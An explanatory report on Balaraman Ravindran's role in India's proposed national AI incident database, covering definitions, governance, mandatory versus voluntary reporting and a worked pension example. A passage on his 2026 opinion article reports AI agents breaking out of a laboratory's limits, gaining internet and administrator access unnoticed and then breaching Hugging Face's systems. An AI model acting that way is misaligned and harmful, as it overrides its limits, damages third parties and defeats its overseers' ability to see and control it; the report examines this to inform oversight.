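# Balaraman Ravindran and the proposal for a national AI incidents database in India

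## Why Ravindran wants India to record AI harm

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), led the two official committees that in 2025 proposed a national database of AI incidents for India. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as a diagnostic tool missing a tumour or a fraudster using a deepfake to empty a bank account. The database would gather reports of such events so that ministries and regulators could see which harms recur, and where. India has no dedicated AI law, and the committees did not ask for one, but they wanted the records partly to find out whether the country will need one.

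At IIT Madras, Ravindran runs the Centre for Responsible AI and is also head of the Department of Data Science and AI. He also headed the subcommittee on AI governance under an advisory group of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, according to a summary by USISPF, a US-India business forum, titled *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In July 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, made him chairman of a second committee, which reworked the subcommittee's draft. He chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and has since joined the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

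The proposal appears in three documents. The subcommittee's "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development", which MeitY published for comment in January 2025, recommended a database to build evidence on actual risks, according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). In October, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) set out a detailed design. Ravindran wrote this discussion paper with Geetha Raju, a senior policy analyst at his centre. In November, MeitY released the second committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which recommend the database to the government. Ravindran is listed as an author only on the October paper. The other two documents are collective work, and the committee behind the Guidelines included ministry officials, a lawyer and the co-founder of a technology think tank.

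### Light-touch and risk-based regulation

Light-touch regulation means relying on existing laws and voluntary measures, with few new duties or approvals for companies. In March 2024, India's government issued an advisory telling companies to obtain its permission before deploying certain AI models, then replaced it after sharp criticism (Carnegie India, 2024). The committee behind the Guidelines instead advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they deem them necessary.

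Ravindran defended that choice at the launch, according to the news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). He said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want people to see "something that throttles AI adoption in India". In the same report, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, indicated that the government had no immediate plans for an AI law but would act swiftly if an urgent need arose.

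Risk-based regulation is a separate idea, in which duties grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm a system could cause. It can be strict, as in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and puts stringent requirements on the high-risk ones. India's committee also wanted to sort systems by risk, but with much less compulsion. Under the Guidelines, the maker of a low-risk application might only publish a transparency report and run a complaints channel, while a company using AI in health or finance might need additional safeguards. Liability would also rise with a company's role and the risk it could foresee, and would depend on the care it took.

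### From incident records to rules

The case for the database starts from the committee's judgement in the Guidelines that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage, "given the current assessment of risks", because existing laws already cover many of the harms. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A developer who trains a model on personal data without consent is subject to the data protection act. The committee also saw gaps, and singled out the law against prenatal sex selection because a model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. It called for an urgent review of the relevant laws.

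If duties are to be proportionate to risk, somebody has to decide which uses of AI are risky. The committee listed six broad categories of risk, from malicious use to loss of control, but it took them from a literature review, so they do not show how often each harm occurs in India or whom it hurts. The committee therefore recommended a risk classification for India and an incident database to inform it. The records would help policymakers learn what kinds of harm AI causes, how it contributes to them, when they usually occur and what their main causes are.

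Very little of this evidence exists today. According to one count in the UN telecommunication agency's *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024*, AIAAIC, a public tracker of AI incidents and controversies, listed 21 incidents for India (2.3% of the total) and 424 for the United States (46.9%). India has more than four times as many people as the United States, and Raju and Ravindran cite research that ranks it first globally for AI adoption. It seems more likely that the tracker missed most Indian cases than that so few occurred, though the count alone can't establish which is true.

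The committee wants incident reports to build a risk classification, but Raju and Ravindran argue that reporting in India is inefficient and unclear partly because it lacks a standard classification. So someone has to start with provisional categories and revise them as cases come in. Raju and Ravindran accept this, since they propose periodic audits of the database that would also update its categories.

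The last step is to use the evidence to make binding rules. The Guidelines allow for new rights or obligations if existing regulations cannot deal with an emerging risk, and regulators may make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures. For example, if banks had voluntarily agreed to test their loan-scoring models for bias, and the same wrongful refusals were then recorded at several lenders that had skipped the test, the central bank would have grounds to make it compulsory for lenders without requiring it of anyone else. The committee's recommendations set no threshold for such a step, so regulators would have to judge how many cases are enough, and how serious they must be.

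The sex-selection example is harder to capture in incident reports, because the people who know that a clinic has misused a radiology model are mostly those responsible, and they have every reason to keep quiet. Incident records are a better guide to errors than to deliberate abuse of this kind, and a government that waited for reports before closing that gap could leave it open for a long time.

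Raju and Ravindran make a shorter argument for the database. Given India's focus on innovation, they write, it is "neither feasible nor productive" to anticipate and prevent every incident in advance. If India allows systems to be deployed before every failure has been foreseen, it needs a way to learn from the failures that occur. Raju and Ravindran would require developers and deployers of high-risk public systems to report incidents, while the committee would encourage organisations to report without the threat of penalties.

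### What Ravindran has said himself

Ravindran's spoken remarks on incident reporting are brief. The clearest is in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a June 2026 podcast interview that Carnegie India published with a machine-made transcript. The interviewer, Nidhi Singh, had described the Guidelines as "techno-legal". The term means that a legal requirement is built into the technology itself, as when a data-sharing system releases a person's records only after receiving a digital consent token. Ravindran answered that this was one part of the approach and that the technology "is not there yet", so India had to think about self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident-reporting mechanisms "that can surface what is happening on the ground".

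Ravindran's reason in the interview differs somewhat from the committee's. The Guidelines present the database mainly as a way to classify risks, while he sees reporting as a way to make up for technical controls that do not yet work well enough. The two reasons are compatible, but his implies that reporting matters most before those controls mature, which is an argument for starting soon.

Later in the interview, Ravindran said that people do not know which issues to worry about unless they measure something. He was talking about the usage data that AI companies had promised at the February summit to publish, and his example was how job profiles will change in a country. The reasoning also applies reasonably well to incidents, though he did not make that connection himself.

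By September 2026 Ravindran was arguing in print for firmer measures. The standfirst of *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article by Ravindran and Joshi (2026), calls for independent system checks, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting. The article's main example is a series of break-outs at a leading AI laboratory. Copies of an unreleased model gained internet access within two weeks of a training run and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the agents crashed a server. During a later evaluation, about 700 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI research. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure afterwards. The laboratory needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to understand fully what had happened.

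The most important detail for a case about reporting is that the laboratory could not reconstruct the event from its own records and depended on what the victim made public. Ravindran had already recommended mandatory reporting for high-risk public systems in his October 2025 paper with Raju. The softer line in the Guidelines may reflect what a committee of officials and outside experts could agree on more than what Ravindran, its chairman, prefers.

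### Evidence that comes late

The weakest point in the official argument is the order of events. MeitY told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering an AI law, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, and by November 2024 the ministry's preference for light regulation was well known. The subcommittee proposed the database two months later. So the "current assessment of risks" that justified having no AI law came before the evidence that the same committee said India still had to collect. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, had pressed MeitY for an enforceable, rights-based model and objected in an article for The Wire to relying mainly on voluntary ethics.

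The committee has a partial answer. A lawyer can tell from the text of the Information Technology Act whether it covers impersonation by deepfake, without counting incidents. But the committee had little evidence on whether police and regulators enforce the act in such cases. The starting point also determines who bears the risk while evidence accumulates. Companies remain free to act, and people harmed by AI have to rely on existing remedies.

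Indian policymakers have meanwhile begun moving toward AI rules before the records exist. In July 2026 Krishnan spoke of "a well-calibrated set of rules" that AI platforms must follow, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He cited American controls on access to frontier models as a sign of how thinking had changed. In October the telecom regulator proposed that operators approve AI systems before use and report critical and high-severity incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). A reporting duty would create the kind of record the committees wanted, but it would reverse their sequence, in which records come before binding duties.

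A second objection is that an incident record begins only after somebody has suffered harm. Ravindran's own comments strengthen this objection. When Singh asked him about AI models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, he compared many such advances to black swan events, which are rare and unforeseen shocks. "You can plan as much as possible", he said, and then something unforeseen happens. A database of past incidents would give little warning of a new capability. Ravindran said defenders should use the same models to find and patch flaws before attackers do.

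In the Guidelines, the committee also included measures that do not depend on incident reports. It recommended horizon-scanning and scenario planning to anticipate developments that have not yet been recorded. It wanted human oversight in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure, so that a person can review or override a system's output before it does damage. Where people are too slow to intervene, as in high-speed algorithmic trading, it suggested circuit breakers and automated checks.

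Raju and Ravindran reply with two categories from incident reporting. They define a near miss as an event that could have led to an AI incident, and an AI hazard as an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm. Records of both would let regulators learn from accidents that almost happened. The first break-out in the Hugging Face affair looks like such a case, since the agents escaped their limits weeks before they damaged another company. A prompt report might have warned others.

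But people can report only the near misses they notice, and at that laboratory nobody noticed until the server crashed. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which receives reports of cybersecurity incidents, said in October 2026 that most of the companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know they had been breached, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). If victims miss completed attacks, they will miss more of the failed ones. This is a good reason to pair reporting with the independent inspectors that Ravindran and Joshi argue for.

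Asked which safety risk gets too little attention, Ravindran told Singh he would pick the human response to AI, particularly emotional dependence, and he wondered what it would do to children. The October paper counts psychological harm among the harms that make an event an AI incident. But when dependence builds over several years, there is no obvious event to report, so a database would probably record it only if it ended in a crisis.

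## Deciding what to record, who must report and who runs the database

The subcommittee, the later committee, and Raju and Ravindran all want a national database. They disagree about what it should record and who should run it, and most sharply about whether companies should have to report incidents.

### What counts as an incident

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* contain two different definitions of an AI incident. In recommending the database, the committee cites the OECD's definition, which requires that a system's development, use or malfunction actually lead to harm. The glossary is looser about harm, counting any event in which a system breaks down or does something nobody intended or could predict, so long as this is "potentially causing harm or violating legal rights".

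Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse notices the error before giving it. This is not an incident under the OECD definition, because the patient was not harmed, but it is one under the glossary definition, because the system malfunctioned and could have hurt somebody.

Counting potential harm as well as actual harm can reverse a comparison between hospitals. Suppose the system at one hospital makes 50 such errors in a year and nurses catch 48 of them, while a different system at a hospital of the same size makes 10 and staff catch 2. If a regulator counts only actual harm, the first hospital has 2 incidents and the second has 8. If it also counts potential harm, the first has 50 and the second has 10. The regulator needs both figures to see that the first hospital has the worse system and the second has the weaker checks.

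The glossary definition is also narrower in one respect because, read strictly, it requires a malfunction. When a fraudster uses a deepfake to impersonate someone, the software usually does what its user asked, so the fraud wouldn't count as an incident, even though the committee gives deepfakes as an example of malicious use. The OECD definition would count it because it also covers harm from the use of a system. A database built on the glossary definition could record many harmless malfunctions and miss many of these scams.

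The subcommittee took a very broad view of what to record. Its examples, as reported by Hindustan Times (2025), included cybersecurity incidents, system failures, privacy violations, discriminatory outcomes and "unexpected emergent behaviour". The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, responded to the consultation by asking for a clear definition of risk, because people use the word to mean different things. It could mean a company losing clients because of an AI system, or a person losing health insurance because of a biased model. A policymaker would learn very little from a single total that combined the two.

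Raju and Ravindran list nine kinds of harm, any one of which makes an event an incident:

- injury or harm to health
- financial loss
- damage to reputation
- psychological harm
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- threats to national security
- violation of constitutional rights or legal obligations
- environmental harm
- "AI-enabled harms or cyber incidents"

They also want to know which component was at fault, such as the training data or the user interface, and which principle the event breached, such as fairness or privacy. They have a separate term for near misses, so their database could include the dosing errors that nurses caught without confusing them with the injuries.

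The last item on the list makes the distinction between incidents and near misses less clear, because it includes malfunctions, failures and unforeseen behaviour. A tenfold dose is a malfunction, so one analyst could log it as an incident even though the nurse caught it, while another could log it as a near miss. Treating malfunctions as causes of harm instead would solve the problem.

### Who runs it

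The subcommittee chose a Technical Secretariat, a new advisory unit inside MeitY, to "establish, house, and operate" the database. Ministry officials, outside recruits, young professionals and consultants would have staffed the Secretariat. USISPF thought this necessary because the ministry lacked the capacity for the work. The database's statement of purpose closely follows the wording of the AI Incident Database, an existing public collection of incident reports, including the phrase "repeated bad outcomes".

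Several respondents worried about independence. In *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025) warned of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. They feared that projects run by the government or large technology companies would get preferential treatment, and suggested an oversight body with members from academia, industry and civil society. The Centre for Internet & Society wanted a cap on the share of industry representatives and full disclosure of experts' affiliations.

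They had good reason to worry, because MeitY also runs the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power and supports companies that build Indian models. A unit inside the ministry would have to record the failures of systems the ministry had helped pay for.

The consultation closed on 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, and drew more than 2,500 submissions. In the Guidelines, the later committee dropped the Technical Secretariat and named no host for the central database. It did describe a structure in which regulators and other authorised bodies would keep their own databases in a common format, and a national system would query them and collect the results.

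Under such a federated database, the central bank might hold reports from lenders and a health agency might hold reports from hospitals. An official who wanted every case of a model wrongly denying someone a service could search both at once if they used the same fields and categories. Each regulator would keep control of its sensitive details. But the national system could count only what the local ones had recorded, so a sector with a slow regulator would look safer than it was. Raju and Ravindran point out that some Indian sectors have no regulator at all, and suggest involving the relevant government department instead. A fraud involving both a phone network and a bank might also appear twice unless somebody matched the records.

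The committee wants these databases to also hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks. The Centre for Internet & Society had asked for the database to be open to researchers and civil society. Both are possible only if different users see different parts of the database. Raju and Ravindran propose roughly this, with access based on a person's role.

Raju and Ravindran would put an independent ombudsman in charge of a federated database because, they argue, no agency does for AI incidents what CERT-In does for cybersecurity. An ombudsman is usually an outside official who investigates complaints against organisations, but theirs would be a board. It would have full-time analysts and editors who check reports, and a part-time advisory committee that allocates funding and might even decide to shut down a critical service.

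However, the details of their proposal weaken the board's independence. The board would sit under the IndiaAI Mission, and elsewhere in the paper they suggest that the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Mission, could govern the system. Either way, the system would belong to a programme meant to spread AI. They propose neither a separate budget nor protected appointments, though both would help.

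On the advice of experts they consulted, they would also change the body's role over time, from collecting incidents to monitoring them and eventually acting as a regulator. Starting modestly makes sense when nobody has experience of the work, but a company deciding whether to send a candid report early on would know that the body might later regulate it.

### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

The subcommittee first proposed requiring only public-sector organisations to report, while encouraging private companies to do so. It wanted a focus on "harm mitigation, not fault finding", according to Hindustan Times. The Centre for Internet & Society objected that public bodies often deploy systems that others built, and may know little about how they work. For instance, a pensions department might notice that a fraud-detection model had stopped the wrong payments, but only the private vendor, which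 would have had no duty to report, could tell whether the training data had caused the error.

The committee left even this limited duty out of the Guidelines. It would instead encourage public bodies, companies and individuals to report, with protection for confidentiality and "without the threat of penalties". Sridhar (2025) had the earlier proposal in view in *India’s AI Governance Guidelines Report*. She welcomed the database but warned that voluntary commitments and reporting could dilute the measures, and that companies might do the bare minimum.

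If a company discovers that its hiring software has been rejecting qualified applicants with disabilities, a promise of no penalties removes one deterrent to reporting the problem but gives the company little incentive to do so. The company can learn from other firms' reports whether or not it files its own. Filing also takes staff time and creates a document that a rejected applicant's lawyer could seek as evidence.

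The promise is also weaker than it sounds. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the committee tells regulators to enforce existing law when the use of an AI system breaks it, and lists disability law among the statutes that apply to hiring tools. The committee doesn't say whether a regulator could use a company's own report against it. It also suggests that law enforcement agencies help determine how incident reports are used in risk frameworks for sensitive sectors.

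Raju and Ravindran would make reporting mandatory for the developers, deployers and providers of high-risk systems, and voluntary for lower-risk systems. They drew on a proposal by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. They added a closed community of trusted developers, whistleblowers and others known to the database team, who would start reporting before anyone else.

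It is unclear how far their reporting duty would reach. One recommendation extends it to organisations that use AI in their daily work, which could include a shop with a chatbot. India also has no official list of high-risk systems, as they acknowledge, so companies could not yet tell whether the duty applied to them. Dadhich and colleagues had already asked the subcommittee for risk tiers and clearer rules on how companies should comply with incident reporting.

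After an incident, sector regulators could fine the responsible entity (the person or organisation formally accountable for it) or take the system out of use. The database team would notify the regulator of every incident it published. A company that reported its own incident would therefore be reporting itself to the regulator that could punish it.

If a company is fined D for an incident, plus an extra C if it hid the incident, and hidden incidents come to light with probability p, then reporting costs it D and hiding costs it p(D + C) on average. A company that cares only about fines will therefore report when C is larger than D(1 − p)/p. If one hidden incident in five comes to light, the fine for hiding has to be more than four times the fine for the incident itself. Raju and Ravindran discuss fines for incidents but propose no separate fine for hiding them, and without one a company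 that expects a fine does better by staying silent.

If the regulator waives D for companies that report promptly, they pay no fine for reporting, and even a small penalty for hiding an incident gives them more reason to report it. So the two approaches can be combined. The law would require reports on high-risk systems and punish companies that failed to report, but it would not punish an honest mistake that a company reported promptly. Regulators could still switch off a dangerous system, since that protects people whether or not anyone was at fault, and they could punish recklessness using evidence they had gathered themselves.

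India has a partial precedent in finance. In 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, recommended that supervisors take a "tolerant" view of first-time or one-off errors by AI systems, and that financial firms report incidents in good faith. The Guidelines note the advice about tolerance but stress that the rule of law is paramount. Parliament or the regulators would have to write a waiver into binding rules to make it reliable, because a promise from the database's operator would not bind a court.

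Companies also fear bad publicity, which waiving fines can't prevent. Raju and Ravindran would remove the names of the reporter and the responsible entity before publication, so that deployers could report candidly. But they would also have the responsible entity post an alert about the incident on its website, and a journalist could match that alert to the anonymized report within minutes. Public alerts make sense when users need to protect themselves, for example by changing a password, but requiring one for every incident defeats the purpose of anonymity.

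### Complaints from people harmed by AI

The committee also wants every organisation that deploys AI to run a complaints channel that is easy to find, works in several languages and lets people complain without fear of retaliation. The Guidelines keep these channels separate from the incident database, and there is a good argument for doing so. A person who complains wants a remedy from a particular company, and somebody has to decide who was at fault. That would be hard to combine with the database's promise of no penalties for companies.

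The separation would keep some useful information out of the database, because people harmed by AI often know things that the company doesn't know or would rather not report. The committee wants individuals to send reports to the database, but anyone seeking redress would also have to complain to the company, and many people would not bother to do both. Companies could pass anonymised summaries of the complaints they receive to the database. The committee asks them to analyse complaints and use them to improve their products, but doesn't ask them to share the results.

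Raju and Ravindran link complaints and incidents more closely. They propose that a complaint go first to the organisation concerned and then, if that fails, to the national level, with an independent review, a right of appeal and qualified human experts. They give the example of elderly people in rural areas who must pass facial recognition to receive a pension. They want such users to have a toll-free voice line, forms that work on basic phones and local helpers. Without these, most reports would come from people already comfortable with technology.

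Deciding an appeal means ruling on a particular company, so the national tier could not avoid finding fault. If the same board ran both the appeals and the confidential reports, companies would reasonably suspect that information would leak between the two. The ombudsman could handle the appeals and a separate technical team could hold the reports, though the paper doesn't suggest this.

### The timetable and progress by December 2026

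The idea predates all three documents. Hindustan Times noted that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, made a similar recommendation in 2021. In the Guidelines, the committee planned the groundwork for the database for the short term and its operation for the medium term, but gave no dates. It also planned India's risk classification for the short term, before the database meant to inform it would be operating.

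The short-term list includes an AI Governance Group, a small permanent body to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. The committee suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as its chair, with a panel of technical and policy experts in support. The IndiaAI Mission had already set up the AI Safety Institute, according to Krishnan's foreword to the Guidelines. The committee asked the institute to work on research, testing and draft standards, but not to run the database.

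In January 2026 the Principal Scientific Adviser's office returned to the subject with a white paper that proposed a national database with reports from government, private companies and the public, and a committee of experts to keep the process fair, according to Aryan in *National Database for AI Mishaps*. An account in *Tech Ticker* (2026), apparently of the same paper, adds mandatory disclosures and audits for AI platforms, which are stricter than anything the committee had recommended two months earlier. It also describes platforms coordinating their incident reports to curb deepfakes. A site that removed a fake video, for example, could alert the others so they could look out for the same uploader.

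It is unclear whether MeitY had set up the AI Governance Group or opened a national reporting portal by December 2026. A parliamentary committee reviewed India's AI policy in March and recommended exploring a comprehensive law against misuse. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* mentions the Guidelines and a planned centre for dealing with harmful content but no incident database, though a short summary could easily leave one out. Ravindran's call in September for mandatory reporting is better evidence, at least that he did not think the existing arrangements were enough.

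Telecoms has the most detailed plans of any sector. In May 2025, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a draft schema for AI incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. A schema sets the fields that every record must contain, which gives a federated database the common format it needs. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists fields for the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm. Grover (2025) reported in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* that the draft covers the harmful effects of automated decisions as well as network failures.

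The centre's Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology had argued for this kind of standardisation in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), which attributes the difficulty of collecting reliable incident data to the lack of standard protocols. Agarwal also sat on the committee behind the Guidelines, which still described the telecom schema as a draft in November 2025. If the telecom regulator goes ahead with its October 2026 proposal to make operators report serious incidents, and has them use this schema, their reports could give India its first steady supply of comparable records.

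## Handling a report from first notice to policy change

Raju and Ravindran divide the handling of an incident into six steps: identification, reporting, assessment, publication, response and resolution. Every quarter, experts would look for patterns across the records and recommend policy changes. The paper is fairly precise about who does what, but it leaves most deadlines and several grading rules for later.

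To see how the steps fit together, suppose a state welfare department pays elderly people in rural areas 1,000 rupees a month, and each of them must pass a face-recognition check before every payment. The software scores how closely a new photograph matches a stored one and refuses anyone who scores below a threshold. In March the vendor raises the threshold to keep out impostors. This also excludes 12,000 genuine pensioners whose faces have aged since the department took the stored photographs. They miss the payments due on 1 April and 1 May, a total of 24 million rupees, before the department fixes the problem. Raju and Ravindran include the loss of a pension in their list of harms, so this would count as an incident.

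### Noticing and reporting the failure

In the identification step, software would search news articles, court filings, research and other incident databases for incidents, and developers, users, journalists and others would also watch for them. Both methods could miss the pensioners' refused payments for weeks. At the payment counter, each refusal looks like the result of one bad photograph, and the pensioner may not know that AI is involved. A news search finds nothing until a newspaper reports the refusals. If the department and the vendor checked, they could see at once that refusals had jumped.

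Raju and Ravindran also propose a registry called Public Sector AI Watch, which would list the AI systems that government bodies use on the public, along with their users and known limitations. A village volunteer could look up the pension scheme and learn that it relies on face recognition. If the department had recorded that the software is less accurate with old photographs, the volunteer could probably tell what had gone wrong.

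The volunteer could then fill in a report on a web portal or through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. Both channels would work in regional languages and take reports from communities as well as individuals. But the draft form isn't ready for this, because it requires images or videos and makes the description of the incident optional, although Raju and Ravindran say elsewhere that reporters need not supply verifiable evidence. A pensioner with a basic phone could explain what happened but might have no picture of it.

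The form is also supposed to flag similar incidents, so that analysts don't get the same report many times. If 40 villages report the same fault, the system should link their reports and add up the number of people affected, because discarding 39 of them as duplicates would make a failure across the state look like a problem in one village.

Raju and Ravindran would start with their closed group of trusted reporters, then add mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting by organisations and finally reports from citizens. Starting with a small group of experienced reporters is a sensible way to find faults in the procedure. But if the pension failure happened in the first stage, the volunteer would have nowhere to send a report, and the case would reach the database only if a member of the group reported it or the database team found it in the news.

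They also suggest a pilot in one critical sector, such as healthcare, finance or education, covering one or two uses of AI. Welfare payments would be a better choice, with the WhatsApp channel open from the first day, because the design is most likely to fail at collecting reports from people with little experience of technology.

### Why the 72-hour deadline would not apply

Raju and Ravindran want to borrow reporting deadlines from existing law. Their Indian example is the data protection act of 2023, which they say requires an organisation to report a personal-data breach to the Data Protection Board within 72 hours of learning of it. They would apply the same limit to AI incidents that involve unauthorised access to personal data or its disclosure.

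The government issued the final rules a month after their paper. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require an organisation to tell the board and every affected person about a breach "without delay". The 72-hour limit applies to sending the board a fuller account, including causes and remedies, and the board can extend it. An organisation that fails to notify faces a penalty of up to 2 billion rupees, according to PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government explainer.

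None of this is in force yet. The duty begins 18 months after the rules' publication. Sharma gives that date as 13 May 2027 in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. Chaudhary (2026) writes in *India's Data Protection Board* that the board was "established in law, absent in fact" in August 2026.

Even if the rule were in force, it wouldn't cover the pensioners, because it concerns the security of personal data. The department was entitled to use the photographs, and nobody stole, leaked or lost them. A security firm warns that a ransomware attack may count as a breach even if the attackers take no data, according to Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner*. But ransomware locks an organisation out of its records, while the pension records were available throughout. If a corrupted file of photographs had caused the refusals,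 a lawyer could argue that the data had lost its integrity, but a badly chosen threshold doesn't alter the data.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, make the general point that risks such as algorithmic bias fall outside traditional data protection and cybersecurity frameworks. Under the Raju and Ravindran design, the department might have to report the pension failure but have no deadline for doing so. Someone would have to set a separate deadline for reporting cases in which people are wrongly refused a public service.

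### Checking the report

An incident analyst would first check whether the report is true and whether the incident is ongoing. The analyst would then categorize the incident by risk and harm and grade it so the team knows which cases to handle first.

Raju and Ravindran say that analysts should set priorities by severity and impact alone, whether or not the reporter has evidence. This helps people who can't document what happened to them. But Raju and Ravindran also list the veracity of a report among the factors that determine severity, which leaves an analyst unsure whether to rate an unproven report as less severe. It would be better to score separately how bad the incident would be if the report were true and how likely the report is to be true. A report that 12,000 people have lost their pensions deserves a call to the department that day, even if it has only a 30% chance of being true.

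To confirm the cause, the analyst would need the software's logs, which show each similarity score and the threshold in use. The logs would also help the analyst classify the case. It would belong under unequal performance across groups if the software refused old people much more often than young ones, or under lack of robustness if it refused anyone photographed in poor light.

Only the department and the vendor have those logs. Raju and Ravindran acknowledge this problem and illustrate it by testing a model with harmful prompts. When a model flags a query as a policy violation and hides the harmful content, a user's screenshot no longer proves what the content was. They recommend asking deployers directly for the logs. This works if the deployer cooperates, but in the pension case the department would have to supply the main evidence against itself.

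The data protection rules will help a little from May 2027, when organisations must start logging how they process personal data and keeping those logs for at least a year. But this duty doesn't entitle an incident analyst to see the logs, and organisations must normally erase them after the required period, so the evidence may be gone by the time a late report arrives. For public systems, the government could include a right of access in its contracts with vendors.

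Without the logs, analysts could still compare the department's payments for March and April, and ask local officials to identify 100 of the refused pensioners in person. If 95 proved genuine, the department would find it hard to dismiss the report.

### Grading the harm

Raju and Ravindran propose a severity scale with separate thresholds for each kind of harm, but they give numbers only for physical harm:

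- negligible: no injuries
- minor: minor injuries
- substantial: moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths
- severe: 1 to 99 deaths
- catastrophic: 100 to 1 million deaths

The proposal classifies an incident that kills more than a million people as an "AI disaster", but its glossary uses the same term for a severe incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its ability to cope, with no minimum number of deaths. The two definitions need reconciling. The catastrophic grade is also too wide, because it would rank an incident that killed 150 people the same as one that killed 900,000.

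A separate four-level scale covers the impact on a system's functioning. The impact is low if occasional wrong outputs barely affect users, medium if some users face a temporary disruption, high if a major malfunction causes widespread wrong decisions, and critical if the system fails completely or dangerously.

The pension failure rates as negligible on the physical scale, unless somebody fell ill because they couldn't afford food or medicine. It probably rates as high on the functioning scale, since 12,000 wrong refusals are widespread wrong decisions. A department that wanted to play it down could call it a temporary disruption for some users, which would rate as medium.

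Neither grade measures the main harm, lost money, because the financial thresholds are still unwritten. Whoever writes them will have to decide how to compare one large loss with many small ones. The department withheld 24 million rupees, so a threshold based on totals would rank a company's loss of 30 million rupees higher, even if the company barely noticed. Each pensioner lost only 2,000 rupees, but that may have been most of what they had to live on for two months. A threshold that accounted for people's incomes would rank the pensioners' losses higher.

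Raju and Ravindran don't explain how to combine grades either. Averaging negligible and high would push the pension case down the queue, so the team should act on the highest grade an incident receives on any scale.

### Publishing the incident

An editor would anonymise the report and standardise its language. After a managing editor approved it, the system would add the incident to the database and generate an incident note, which would go to the responsible entity and the sector's regulator. The note would include the entity's name, the severity rating and a summary of the impact.

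When there is no regulator, a government department might take its place, as with a welfare pension. But the same department could easily be running the face check, in which case it would receive the note both as the responsible entity and as its own supervisor. The state's auditors would be a better choice of supervisor.

The reporter would receive an acknowledgement by email within N days of approval. Raju and Ravindran note that CERT-In acknowledges reports within two working days, but they don't adopt that figure, and their N days start only after the assessment. A volunteer who reported through WhatsApp may not have given an email address. An automatic reply in the same chat, with a case number, would be a simple way to solve both problems.

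Removing the department's name would do little to hide its identity. Only one department runs pensions in the state, and anyone who could search Public Sector AI Watch could confirm which system it uses. The department would also identify itself by posting the alert that is supposed to appear on its website within M days of receiving the note, although a footnote calls such disclosures voluntary. Raju and Ravindran want government bodies to lead by example with transparent reporting, so the database could name public bodies and protect the individuals who report them.

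The website alert would reach few of the pensioners. The data protection rules are better because they require an organisation to contact each affected person through their account or registered contact details. The department could similarly text each affected pensioner, and put up notices at payment counters for those without phones.

### Responding before the next payment

Within M + K days of receiving the incident note, the responsible entity would send the regulator and the incident team a response note covering the cause, the people affected, the cost and the action taken. In the pension case, the department could suspend the face check, let staff approve people by hand, or have the vendor lower the threshold.

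Raju and Ravindran use two cases to show how the urgency of a response should vary. nH Predict, an algorithm that managed insurance claims in the United States, denied elderly people care that their doctors had recommended. Raju and Ravindran think this called for a rapid and mandatory response, such as restricting the algorithm and reimbursing patients. For YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which amplified harmful content, they think gradual changes and voluntary measures were enough. The pension failure is much closer to the first case.

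But they give no values for N, M or K, and the assessment has no deadline. If the volunteer reports the problem on 5 April, the assessment takes 10 days, M is 7 and K is 14, the department's response note is due on 6 May, five days after the second missed payment. The department could therefore withhold another 12 million rupees even if everyone met every deadline.

The department should therefore pay everyone refused only because of the face check while the team investigates. Even if 600 of them were impostors, the department would lose 600,000 rupees a month to fraud and get 12 million to genuine pensioners. Raju and Ravindran make a similar suggestion when they call for human oversight, other ways to verify identity and faster resolution in systems that serve digitally disadvantaged people.

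The department and the vendor might also blame each other. Raju and Ravindran would use the contracts and service agreements between the two parties to settle who is responsible, which works only if those documents specify who may change the threshold and who must test it. Ravindran has since co-written a working paper that questions whether India's consumer law can assign responsibility for harm from AI products, according to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?*.

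### Closing the case

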